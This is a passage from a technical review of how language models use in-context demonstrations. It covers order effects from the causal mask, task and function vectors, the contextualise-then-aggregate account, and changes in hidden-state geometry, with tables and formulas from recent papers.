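The model predicts its answer from the last token's hidden state in the final layer, so any effect of order on the answer must appear in that hidden state. *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared this hidden state across all 120 orders of five demonstrations. The hidden states tended to cluster by which demonstration came first and, more weakly, by which came last. This pattern held in several model families, on tasks from sentiment analysis to reversing strings of letters. Small changes to the input also affected the hidden state most when they were near the start or end of the prompt.

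To explain the clusters, the paper proves that, under certain conditions, the hidden states of all tokens in an idealised transformer without MLPs converge on a single point as layers are added. With a causal mask, the first token's state depends only on itself, so that token alone determines the point. Two prompts with the same first token therefore converge on the same point.

This result concerns the first token, though, not the first demonstration. If every prompt begins with the same instruction or start-of-text marker, the result implies that all orders converge together, which doesn't explain separate clusters. The mask provides a simpler explanation. The first demonstration has identical hidden states in all 24 orders that begin with it, whereas the last demonstration's hidden states depend on the order of the other four.

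Pham and colleagues also trained small transformers with and without the causal mask and position encoding. Early tokens had an unusually large influence only in models with the mask. The influence of late tokens depended on both the mask and the type of position encoding. This comparison is cleaner than the one between Llama and Flan-T5, but the models without a mask were also trained to predict the next token, which they could mostly look up in their input. They may therefore have learned to copy rather than to model language.

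The cluster-based search method tries each candidate as the first demonstration and fills the other positions at random. It then uses the prompt that gives the most confident prediction. There are 360 ways to choose and order four demonstrations from six, and the method tries six of them. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks, in percent.

| Model | One random prompt | Most confident of 360 | Most confident of 6 |
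|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 40.2 | 43.9 | 45.9 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 58.3 | 66.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 85.0 | 88.3 | 89.6 |

The method saves time, but the comparison does not show that the gains come from the choice of first demonstration. Generating six entirely random prompts and picking the one that yields the most confident predictions might work as well, and the paper does not include that control. The comparison also does not separate the effect of choosing demonstrations from the effect of ordering them, since different prompts can contain different demonstrations.

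### Moving a passage instead of demonstrations

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Findings of ACL 2026) tests the effect of the causal mask most directly. Its prompts contain a passage, a question and four answer options. Across 21 models, accuracy averaged 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last, a gap of 14.7 points. When the passage comes last, the options' hidden states cannot contain any information from it, so all the matching between the passage and the options has to happen at the final token.

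The paper tests two rival explanations and finds evidence against both. Forgetting the options while reading the passage does not seem to explain the gap, because models recalled 94.7% of them with the passage last and 93.5% with it first. Unfamiliarity with the format does not seem to explain much of it either, because five demonstrations of the format added only 3.1 points. Instruction-tuned models also had nearly the same gap as their base versions, but this is weaker evidence against unfamiliarity because both versions may have seen far more text with the passage first.

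Other architectures provide better evidence against unfamiliarity. The gap was 1.4 points in Flan-T5-XL and between −0.4 and 1.5 in two versions of Dream, a diffusion model. It was about 18 points in FalconMamba, which has no attention but does read from left to right. (The paper also cites a gap of zero in BERT and similar models, but they scored at or below chance in both orders.)

The researchers also tested three interventions on the models. When the passage came first, they blocked the options from attending to it. With the passage last, they either patched in option states from the passage-first order or repeated the options at the end. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from the results for individual models.

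| Models | Passage moved last | Passage first, attention blocked | Passage last, states patched | Passage last, options repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | −13 | −13 | −1 | +8 |
| Qwen 2.5 and 3 | −16 | −40 | +9 | +7 |
| Gemma 2 | −14 | −11 | +7 | +11 |

In Llama and Gemma, blocking attention reduced performance about as much as moving the passage did, as the mask explanation predicts. In Qwen, blocking attention reduced performance far more, so it must have disrupted something else too. Patching recovered about half of the lost performance in Qwen and Gemma but none in Llama, and the paper does not explain why. Repeating the options improved performance in all three model families.

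The mask does not explain the whole gap. It hides the passage from all four options equally, yet the drop was 22 points when the right answer was the first option and 10 when it was the last. Attention that favours nearby tokens could cause this difference, as could a bias towards the last option when the model is uncertain.

Models can also compensate by writing out their reasoning, since each new token can draw on both the passage and the options. This reduced the gap from 11.8 to 2.0 points in Gemini 3 Flash. Repeating the prompt lets every token in the second copy draw on all of the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that this improved results in 47 of 70 tests and harmed none, and *PARTREP* (2026) gets similar gains by repeating only selected tokens. These gains in accuracy do not necessarily mean that order matters less.

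The 14.7-point difference in *Lost in the Prompt Order* comes from moving a passage, so it doesn't estimate sensitivity to demonstration order. The same mechanism applies to demonstrations, though. Hidden states computed before relevant text appears lack its information, and later tokens only partly make up for this. The loss in accuracy should usually be smaller for demonstrations, because a worked example makes sense without the others, while an answer option often means little without the passage. The query also still comes after every demonstration. Cobbina and Zhou found a large loss on MMLU when they placed the demonstrations after the query. This is closer to the passage experiment, because the query's hidden states contained nothing from the demonstrations.

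## How separate demonstrations combine into one task signal

A model must combine what it takes from the separate demonstrations in the last token's hidden state. In 2023, two groups of researchers found that much of this information fits into a single vector, which they could copy into a prompt without demonstrations.

### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model processes a few-shot prompt in two steps. The earlier layers turn the demonstrations $S$ into a task vector $\theta$, and the later layers apply it to the query $x$:

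$$\theta = \mathcal{A}(S), \qquad \text{answer} = f(x;\theta)$$

Suppose the task is to name capitals. The researcher gives the model several countries with their capitals, followed by a dummy query such as "Chile →", and records the arrow's hidden state at a middle layer. The model then processes the real query, "Japan →", without the examples, and the researcher overwrites the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the recorded vector. The vector can't contain the answer to the real query because it was recorded on a different one. If the model answers "Tokyo", the vector was enough to specify the task.

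Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, this method kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with demonstrations, compared with 10–20% for the query alone. Hendel and colleagues also injected task vectors into prompts whose demonstrations showed a different task. When the demonstrations changed verbs to the past tense and the vector came from a task with "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

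Todd and colleagues built their function vectors from the outputs of individual attention heads, in four steps:

1. Run the model on correct few-shot prompts for a task and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that they no longer show the task, and run the model again.
3. In the shuffled run, replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. Repeat this for every head.
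4. Select the heads with the largest average effect over many tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

In symbols, the effect of head $a$ and the function vector for task $t$ are

$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a_t) - P(y \mid \tilde p), \qquad v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{H}} \bar a_t$$

where $y$ is the right answer, $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt, $\bar a_t$ is the head's average output on correct prompts, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of selected heads. In GPT-J, this set contained 10 of the model's 448 heads. They attended mainly to the answers in the demonstrations.

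Researchers add a function vector to a hidden state instead of overwriting it. Todd and colleagues did this about a third of the way through the layers, in prompts that contained only a query. GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. With ten demonstrations, both models score 100% on these queries by design, so in GPT-J the vector recovered a little over half of what the demonstrations contributed. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words 'The word "x" means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

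Accuracy after injection is an indirect test, because a vector could restore the right answers without reproducing the demonstrations' other effects. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) therefore compares the probabilities a model gives to all the possible labels after an injection with those it gives after real demonstrations. In four classification tasks, accuracy tended to be higher when the two sets of probabilities were closer.

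### Contextualisation, then aggregation

Neither method shows how a model assembles the vector from several demonstrations. The simplest possibility is that the model extracts the task from each demonstration separately and combines the results at the last token. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is enough in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport.

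The researchers cut the connection between two positions by replacing the keys and values that one supplied to the other with those from a prompt of random words. They first left only the connections from each demonstration's input to its own answer, from each answer to the last token, and from the query to the last token. This circuit kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on the capitalisation and capitals tasks. When they restored some connections from earlier demonstrations to later ones, the circuits kept at least 90% of that accuracy on every task with ten demonstrations.

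Bakalova and colleagues conclude that the model works in two stages. In the first, contextualisation, the hidden states of later demonstrations take in information from earlier ones, mostly in the lower half of the layers. In the second, aggregation, attention heads collect information from the demonstrations at the last token, mostly in the middle and upper layers. The function vector heads belong largely to the second stage.

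Further patching showed that the connections from the answers to the last token carry the relation between input and answer, and that the particular words don't matter. Replacing their content with that of other valid demonstrations left accuracy intact, while mismatched pairs such as "France → London" destroyed it in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, which pairs athletes with sports, the model kept over 90% of its accuracy with mismatched pairs. That task apparently requires only the information that athletes go with sports, which may be why Min and colleagues found that random labels often do little harm. The connections between demonstrations mainly carry the type of input or answer, for example that the answers are cities.

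The aggregating heads also don't seem to match the query to its most similar demonstration. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced the query or key vectors for this step with those from other valid prompts that used different words. It would have changed more in an induction circuit, which relies on such matches.

### One vector per demonstration

If aggregation is a simple sum, each demonstration should contribute its own vector to the total. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured something similar for task vectors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. They summed the selected heads' outputs at the last token to compute a function vector for each prompt, instead of averaging over many prompts.

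To isolate demonstration $i$, they masked the last token's attention so that it could reach only that demonstration and the query. The selected heads then produced a vector $v_i$. With $n$ demonstrations, the question is whether the vector for the full prompt $p$ is close to a weighted sum:

$$v(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i(p)$$

The researchers chose the weights $w_i$ by least squares, which minimises the squared distance between the two sides. They used the same weights for every prompt in a batch, so the weights can vary with position but not with the words in a single prompt.

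The reconstructed vectors closely matched the real ones. In the smallest Gemma model, their mean cosine similarity was at least 0.925, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The mean $R^2$, the share of the variation that the reconstruction explains, was at least 0.875. Both figures hold for the intact model and a version in which the researchers blocked attention between demonstrations to prevent contextualisation.

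One might object that attention is a weighted sum by definition. For a single head this is right. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, write a head's output exactly as

$$u = \lambda u' + b$$

where $u'$ is what the head would output if it could not attend to the demonstrations, $\lambda$ is the share of attention that remains on other tokens, and $b$ is what the head retrieves from the demonstrations. Since $b$ is itself a sum over tokens, it splits into one part per demonstration. But the attention weights in that sum change with every prompt, and masking some demonstrations can change the remaining weights in complicated ways. That one fixed set of weights fits a whole batch is therefore a real finding.

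As a control, Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct each prompt's vector from the demonstration vectors of other prompts for the same task. The cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85, and the $R^2$ 0.70 to 0.80. Most of each vector is thus common to all prompts for a task. The prompt's own demonstrations account for a smaller part, reducing the unexplained variance from about 20–30% to 12.5% or less.

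Injecting the reconstructed vector into a prompt with only a query also recovered most of the accuracy that the real function vector gave. In a small test with 20 demonstrations, covering two tasks and two Gemma models, the reconstructed vectors fit less closely, with cosines from 0.85 to 0.97, but still reached 82% to 112% of the real vectors' accuracy. Injecting a reconstruction from the wrong prompts would be a useful control, since the shared part of the vector might be enough to restore much of the accuracy.

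### Ambiguous demonstrations

Contextualisation matters most when some of the demonstrations fit more than one task. In this prompt, the task is to put verbs into the past tense:

```
let → let
make → made
set → set
sing →
```

The pairs "let → let" and "set → set" fit both the past-tense task and copying, while "make → made" rules out copying. An English-French version uses both ambiguous pairs, such as "menu → menu", and unambiguous ones, such as "soldier → soldat".

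Bakalova and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B still answered 95% of past-tense queries correctly when seven of ten demonstrations were ambiguous. Without contextualisation, accuracy fell to 56%, and most errors were copies. Contextualisation could help by passing information about the right task from the clear demonstrations to the ambiguous ones, or by changing the clear demonstrations in response to the ambiguous ones so that the clear ones count for more.

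To find out, the researchers replaced the information that the last token receives from one type of demonstration with the corresponding information from a prompt containing only that type. This made little difference for the ambiguous demonstrations but drastically reduced accuracy for the clear ones, even though every demonstration in the replacement prompt was clear. So "make → made" is more useful to the model when the pair is processed among ambiguous verbs, which supports the second explanation.

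Wang and colleagues found that attention accounts for much of this. In a past-tense task with ten demonstrations, they put three clear ones in positions 3, 6 and 9 and ambiguous ones in the rest. Without contextualisation, the clear demonstrations received 32% of the function vector heads' attention, barely more than the 30% an equal split would give them. With contextualisation, they received 61%, or about 20% each, compared with less than 6% for each ambiguous demonstration.

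In some other tasks, the heads attended more to clear demonstrations than to ambiguous ones even without contextualisation. The researchers traced this difference to the key vectors. When they replaced the keys of ambiguous demonstrations with those of clear demonstrations from other prompts and left the last token's query vector unchanged, the difference disappeared, and attention again depended mostly on position.

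The last token's query vector, which depends on both the demonstrations and the query, also affects how much the heads attend to each demonstration. In most of the ambiguous tasks, computing this vector from a prompt with unrelated demonstrations shifted attention towards the ambiguous demonstrations. Changing the query mainly reduced the total attention to demonstrations without changing which ones the heads attended to most. The exception was capitalisation, where the query also helped direct attention to the clear demonstrations.

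In unambiguous prompts, contextualisation instead offsets the heads' bias towards late demonstrations. With ten country-capital pairs, the average position of their attention was 5.98 without contextualisation and 5.44 with it, close to the 5.5 that equal attention would give.

### Separating attention from content

Contextualisation can improve the function vector in two ways. It can change how much attention each demonstration gets, which depends on the query and key vectors, or what the heads retrieve from each demonstration, which depends on the value vectors. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran each prompt with and without contextualisation, then combined queries and keys from one run with values from the other. Together with the two unmixed runs, this gives four versions of the function vector.

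Let $F(q, c)$ be the accuracy after injecting a version, taking the best layer and strength of injection. Here $q$ is 1 if the queries and keys are contextualised and 0 if they are not, and $c$ does the same for the values. The contribution of each pathway is its average effect with the other switched off and on, known as its Shapley value:

$$\phi_{\text{attention}} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

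$$\phi_{\text{content}} = \tfrac12\big[F(0,1)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(1,0)\big]$$

Here is an example with invented accuracies:

| | Content not contextualised | Content contextualised |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention not contextualised** | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| **Attention contextualised** | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Contextualising attention adds 0.30 in the left column and 0.35 in the right, an average contribution of 0.325. Contextualising content adds 0.05 in the top row and 0.10 in the bottom row, an average of 0.075. The two averages add up to 0.40, the whole gain from 0.40 to 0.80. Averaging matters because each pathway can add more when the other is already contextualised. Always switching attention first would attribute 0.30 to attention and 0.10 to content.

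The experiment covered 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, number of demonstrations and arrangement. Attention contributed at least 0.05 in 146 of them. Contextualised content did so in 56, and attention also reached that level in 53 of those. The effect of contextualised content was also inconsistent, and sometimes it made the vector worse.

On ordinary prompts, neither pathway reached 0.05 in 48 of 90 combinations. This seems at odds with the large losses that Bakalova and colleagues saw on capitals and capitalisation when they removed contextualisation, but they measured the accuracy of the whole circuit, in which demonstrations also pass information to the query's own hidden state. Injecting a function vector into a new prompt leaves out that effect, and choosing the best injection strength can make up for a weak vector.

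### What this implies for choice and order

None of these experiments measured choice or order sensitivity, so their bearing on either is an inference. If the function vector is a weighted sum, a demonstration's influence depends on what it contributes and on the weight of its position. Suppose we swap the first and last of five demonstrations, and suppose for simplicity that their vectors stay the same. The function vector then changes by

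$$\Delta v = (w_5 - w_1)(v_1 - v_5)$$

Swapping two demonstrations has no effect if their positions have equal weights or the demonstrations contribute equal vectors. It has a large effect if the weights are unequal and one demonstration is clear while the other is misleading. No order would then be good for every set of demonstrations, because a heavily weighted position helps only if a good demonstration occupies it. *Order Matters* found that good orders did not carry over between datasets, which fits this explanation, although the alphabetical ordering in that experiment could also explain the result.

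The table gives the fitted weights for Gemma 2 2B with five demonstrations. In the two ambiguous tasks, the clear demonstrations are in positions 2 and 4.

| Task | Contextualised | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | No | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Country to capital | Yes | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Past tense, ambiguous | No | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
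| Past tense, ambiguous | Yes | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| Simplified to traditional Chinese, ambiguous | No | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Simplified to traditional Chinese, ambiguous | Yes | 0.18 | 0.46 | −0.05 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Both position and ambiguity change the weights. Without contextualisation, the last country-capital pair counts about twice as much as the first. With contextualisation, the weight of the fourth past-tense demonstration, a clear one, rises from 0.32 to 0.50, while that of the ambiguous fifth falls to about zero. The high weight in position 2 is weaker evidence about ambiguity, because position 2 also had the highest weight in four of the five ordinary tasks. (The published weights for the fifth, which matches parks to countries, duplicate a row from another task and are probably a mistake.)

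The individual weights are uncertain because the vectors $v_i$ are very similar, and least squares cannot reliably separate the contributions of similar inputs. Reordering the demonstrations would also change the vectors themselves, because of the causal mask. It is therefore too early to conclude that the best demonstration belongs in second place.

The implications for choosing demonstrations are somewhat firmer. Replacing an ambiguous demonstration with a clear one should improve the function vector, but the gain should shrink as the prompt includes more clear demonstrations, because the heads already concentrate on the clear ones. Researchers could test both inferences by permuting the same demonstrations, measuring how the function vector changes, and checking whether those changes predict which orders give wrong answers.

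### Tasks and formats beyond simple mappings

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that map a word or short phrase to another, and a single fixed vector does worse on tasks that require more analysis of the query. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested GPT-J and Qwen3 4B on sentences such as "I do not call customer service often." With injected vectors, the models found the negating word, "not", with 80–90% accuracy, but found the part of the sentence that it negates with only 0–50% accuracy. The test included only queries that the models answered correctly when given ten demonstrations. The lower accuracy may be partly because the answer is often several words long.

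Xiong and colleagues found a similar limit across four models and eight tasks. Fixed vectors recovered much of the gain from demonstrations on simple tasks, such as changing words to upper case, but not on mathematical reasoning. Their method averages $\lambda$ and $b$ over several prompts for every head and applies both when the prompt has no demonstrations. Because $\lambda$ multiplies what the head computes from the current query, the method's effect varies with the query. This method performed best overall, so describing the task signal as one added vector probably leaves out something that harder tasks require.

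The additive account also covers only the heads the researchers selected in advance. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) show in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that this selection matters. They studied seven relations, such as antonyms and cause and effect, in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors for the same relation had a cosine close to zero between the two formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same format had an average cosine of 0.90 regardless of the relation.

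In one example, the researchers tried to make the model give the opposite of "salty". An antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice prompts favoured an opening bracket. A function vector thus encodes both the task and the expected form of the answer, so some of the common direction that Wang and colleagues found across prompts may represent the format.

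Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose output depended on the relation and varied little with the format. In each of the four models, none of the top five such heads was among the top five function vector heads. Adding up the outputs of these format-independent heads gave a vector that favoured "sweet" whichever format it came from, but these vectors usually affected the answer less than function vectors did when the formats matched. The models evidently encode the relation in a general form, but their few-shot answers depend mainly on heads that mix it with the format.

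### When the task signal forms

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights built up their representation of the task unevenly as they read more demonstrations. The researchers marked each question in their prompts with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". They extracted hidden states from these markers and other formatting tokens, then patched each into the corresponding place in a prompt with only a query.

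A task vector taken from the colon just before the answer restored performance, and on 12 of 14 simple tasks it improved as the number of demonstrations grew. Vectors from the other formatting tokens restored almost no performance in most tasks, yet a linear probe could identify the task from all of these tokens with nearly perfect accuracy. Differences in vocabulary between the tasks may have helped the probe, but it remained accurate on tasks that shared a vocabulary. The task was therefore encoded throughout the prompt, but only certain tokens encoded it in a form that could make the model perform it.

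These results are compatible with the two-stage account. If aggregation happens at the token before the answer, a complete task vector should appear there. Function vector heads attend mostly to the demonstrations' answers, so the formatting tokens are not the main source of the information. Even if the task fails to transfer from a "Q", the model may still use the hidden states before the final colon.

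One vector at one token does not explain all the results, however. The two exceptions were counting tasks, such as counting the fruits in a list of three words. With 32 demonstrations, their task vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy the models reached with the demonstrations in the prompt. For longer answers, the effect of the vector often faded as the model generated text. When the answer combined several different tasks, the vector from the final colon typically supported only the first task, and signals for the later ones appeared at the commas between the parts of the answer. Li and colleagues suggest that models spread the representation of complex tasks over several tokens, and possibly several layers, which their single-token patches would not capture.

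### Demonstrations against instructions

An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital" can specify the same task as a set of demonstrations. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether the two also produce the same function vector. They adapted Todd and colleagues' method to instructions by replacing shuffled demonstrations with irrelevant text of similar length, and applied it to about 50 simple tasks. When a prompt contained only a query, adding the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

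Instruction prompts and demonstration prompts relied mostly on different heads. Of the 20 most important heads for each, 7 were the same in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Chance alone would produce an overlap of less than one head, so the mechanisms are related but far from identical. The heads found with instructions were generally more useful for building demonstration vectors than the heads found with demonstrations were for building instruction vectors. Instruction vectors worked much better in models trained further to follow instructions, while demonstration vectors also worked well in models without that training.

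Adding both the instruction vector and the example vector usually raised accuracy more than adding either one alone. Davidson and colleagues take this as support for combining instructions with examples, but their control weakens the argument, because adding the same vector twice worked about as well for some models and tests. Part of the gain therefore comes from a larger change in the same direction rather than from complementary information.

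The experiments cannot rule out a common representation that function vectors fail to capture. A natural place to look for one would be the heads that Opiełka and colleagues found to depend less on format. However, they selected those heads using only prompts that contained demonstrations, so it is unknown whether the heads respond to instructions in the same way.

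## Whether demonstrations reorganise a model's hidden states

Adding a function vector changes a hidden state directly. Demonstrations in the prompt also change hidden states, and several research groups call this a reorganisation of the model's representations. The term can mean at least three things: every hidden state moves by the same amount, the distances between hidden states change, or information becomes readable that was not readable before.

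### A shift, new distances or new information

In the invented example below, a model reads four reviews, and the hidden state for each is a point in the plane.

| | Start | Shifted | Stretched | Re-sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, positive | (−2, 1) | (3, 6) | (−4, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Film, negative | (−2, −1) | (3, 4) | (−4, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| Book, positive | (2, −1) | (7, 4) | (4, −1) | (2, 1) |
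| Book, negative | (2, 1) | (7, 6) | (4, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Average of the four points | (0, 0) | (5, 5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Distance between the positive reviews | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.25 | 4 |
| Can a line separate films from books? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can a line separate positive from negative? | No | No | No | Yes |

Shifting adds 5 to both coordinates of every point, as adding one function vector to every query would. This changes the average but not the distances between points or what a newly trained probe can recover. Stretching doubles the first coordinate, which changes the distances but not the average or what a new probe can recover. Re-sorting swaps the two book reviews. The distance between the positive reviews falls by only about half a unit, but a linear probe for sentiment can now classify all four reviews correctly, up from at most three before.

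Cosine similarity can mislead here because it depends on where the origin is. When all the points shift, the cosine between the two negative reviews goes from −1 to 0.98, although the distance between them stays the same, so researchers often subtract the average before computing it.

A probe trained before a shift can also fail after it. Before the shift, films have a negative first coordinate and books have a positive one. Afterwards, all four items have a positive one, so the old probe would classify them all as books. The model's output step can fail in the same way because its weights are fixed. A new probe can therefore recover the information perfectly even when the model's output is wrong.

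### The same questions with demonstrations and after fine-tuning

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) studied the distances between models' hidden states. They gave six Llama and Mistral models 9,181 multiple-choice questions from the 57 subjects of MMLU, with up to five demonstrations. They also fine-tuned each model, which changes its weights, and tested it without demonstrations. Demonstrations and fine-tuning had similar effects on accuracy. Llama 3 8B scored 62.1% on the full test without demonstrations, 65.1% with five and 64.8% after fine-tuning.

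For every layer, the researchers collected the last token's hidden state for each question and searched for dense clusters. They then compared the clusters with the subjects using the adjusted Rand index,

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{a - e}{1 - e}$$

where $a$ is the share of question pairs on which the two groupings agree, by putting the pair together in both or apart in both, and $e$ is the share expected by chance. With 57 subjects, most pairs are apart in any grouping, so chance agreement is high. If $a$ is 0.97 and $e$ is 0.95, the index is only 0.02/0.05 = 0.4.

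In Llama 3 8B, the index rose from below 0.27 without demonstrations to 0.82 with five, and it peaked within the first few of the model's 32 layers. In 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4, more than 80% of the questions came from one subject. Fine-tuning changed the early layers little but changed the second half of the model, where questions with the same answer letter clustered together. The index for answer letters reached about 0.25 there, compared with less than 0.05 with demonstrations.

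Hidden states for questions on the same subject may have clustered because the questions shared a prompt, rather than because the demonstrations helped the model understand the subject. The pool of demonstrations held exactly five questions per subject. If they matched the query's subject, as is usual with MMLU, all the questions on astronomy followed the same five examples. Using demonstrations from other subjects would distinguish between these explanations. Accuracy also rose by only three points, so the large change in the early layers did little to improve the answers.

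Llama 3 8B gave the right letter 65% of the time with demonstrations, so its output step could recover the answer even though the index for answer letters was low. Doimo and colleagues point out that points can lie on the correct side of a boundary without forming distinct clusters. The gap between demonstrations and fine-tuning was smaller in the strongest model, Llama 3 70B, where the index for letters was 0.35 to 0.40 with demonstrations and about 0.45 after fine-tuning.

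### Straighter paths

Distances between the tokens of a single prompt can change as well. At any layer, these tokens' hidden states form a path, and Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured how straight it is. They used the angle between successive steps, as *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* did for sequences of demonstrations, but here each step runs from one token's hidden state to the next. Straightening is the fall in the average angle:

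$$\text{straightening at layer } \ell = \bar c_0 - \bar c_\ell$$

Here $\bar c_\ell$ is the average angle at layer $\ell$, and layer 0 is the first transformer layer. Suppose three tokens have hidden states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) at layer 0. The steps between them are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which form an angle of 135 degrees. If their hidden states in a later layer are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), the angle is 45 degrees and the straightening is 90 degrees. On a straight path, each step points towards the next hidden state, which should make the next token easier to predict.

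Hosseini and colleagues tested the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. On ordinary text, the path of the model's hidden states straightened most in layers 15 to 25, and it straightened much less when they shuffled the words. They also used random walks on a hidden grid, in which each word is followed by one of its neighbours. As the walk grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, straightening increased together with the model's scores for permitted next words. The correlation was 0.99, but it is based on averages at only five context lengths, and any two quantities that grow steadily with length would correlate strongly.

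The few-shot results were different. The researchers used up to eight demonstrations, such as "Q: Latvia" followed by "A: Riga", and analysed the prompts that the model answered correctly. They measured three parts of each example separately:

- In the question, straightening fell sharply after the first example and then stayed level.
- In the formatting between question and answer, it rose steadily with each example.
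- In the answer, it did not change significantly for countries and capitals, and showed no consistent pattern in the other tasks.

With riddles, the lists of options straightened from the first example to the eighth, while the answers became significantly less straight.

Predictability explains much of this. The formatting repeats exactly, so the model can continue it with confidence, whereas nothing in the prompt determines which country comes next. The answers are puzzling because demonstrations make them more predictable. Hosseini and colleagues infer that models use a different mechanism for few-shot tasks than for continuous text. That may be right, but an unchanged measure is weak evidence for a different mechanism. Measuring an angle requires three tokens, and "Riga" has fewer, so the result for such answers must depend partly on the surrounding tokens. Hosseini and colleagues also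 did not intervene on straightness, so even in the grid walks it may accompany good predictions without causing them.

### Labels drawn from the model's own hidden states

Labels such as "positive" allow a model to rely on what it already knows about sentiment. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, avoided this by deriving the labels from the model's own hidden states. They averaged the hidden states of a sentence's tokens at one layer to get a vector $h$, chose a direction $w$, and set

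$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot h > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A sentence with $h = (3, -1)$ gets the label 1 for the direction (1, 0) and the label 0 for (0, 1). The model then sees a series of sentences with their labels and must predict the label of the next one.

Most of the directions were principal components. The first component is the direction along which the sentences' vectors vary most, and each later one accounts for less of the variation. The researchers used components between the 1st and the 512th, plus a direction fitted to the dataset's ordinary labels, such as whether an act is morally acceptable. The chosen layer always encoded the label, since a linear probe with the right weights could recover it perfectly for any of these directions. The experiment tested whether the model could discover from examples which direction determined the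 label.

The tests covered eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and prompts with up to 500 sentences. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and it rose faster and further for the ordinary labels and the first eight components than for the 32nd, 128th and 512th. To see whether the hidden states changed too, the researchers measured manifold capacity in the final layer. One starts with a random direction $g$ and finds the closest direction $v^*$ that puts every point with a given label on the same side of a boundary:

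$$\frac{1}{\text{capacity}} = \text{mean of } \lVert v^* - g\rVert^2 \text{ over random } g$$

A smaller adjustment means higher capacity and labels that are easier to separate. As examples accumulated, capacity rose for the directions the models learned well, and points with the same label moved closer together. Capacity stayed low for the later components. Across all conditions, the correlation between capacity and accuracy was 0.83 in the eight models and 0.52 in one model tested on five datasets.

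They also compared the models' answers with those of six simple learning rules applied to the final-layer hidden states. A prototype rule matched best. It averages the hidden states of the examples with each label and picks the label whose average is closer to the new sentence's hidden state. Suppose the hidden states are single numbers, with examples at 1 and 7 for label 1 and at −3 and −2 for label 0. The averages are 4 and −2.5. A new sentence at 0 is closer to −2.5, so the rule gives it label 0, although the nearest example, at 1, has label 1.

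A prototype rule summarises the answers compactly, but it does not explain how the hidden states became separable. Each sentence's final-layer state already contains information from the examples before it, so the model had used those examples before the researchers applied any rule. Rules that adjust a linear boundary after each example could classify the same hidden states more accurately than the prototype rule.

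The poor results for later components show that a model can encode a distinction perfectly and still fail to learn it from hundreds of labelled examples if that distinction accounts for little of the variation among its hidden states. How far this extends to ordinary tasks is uncertain, because they rarely need labels that follow a component as late as the 512th.

### A subspace common to different sets of demonstrations

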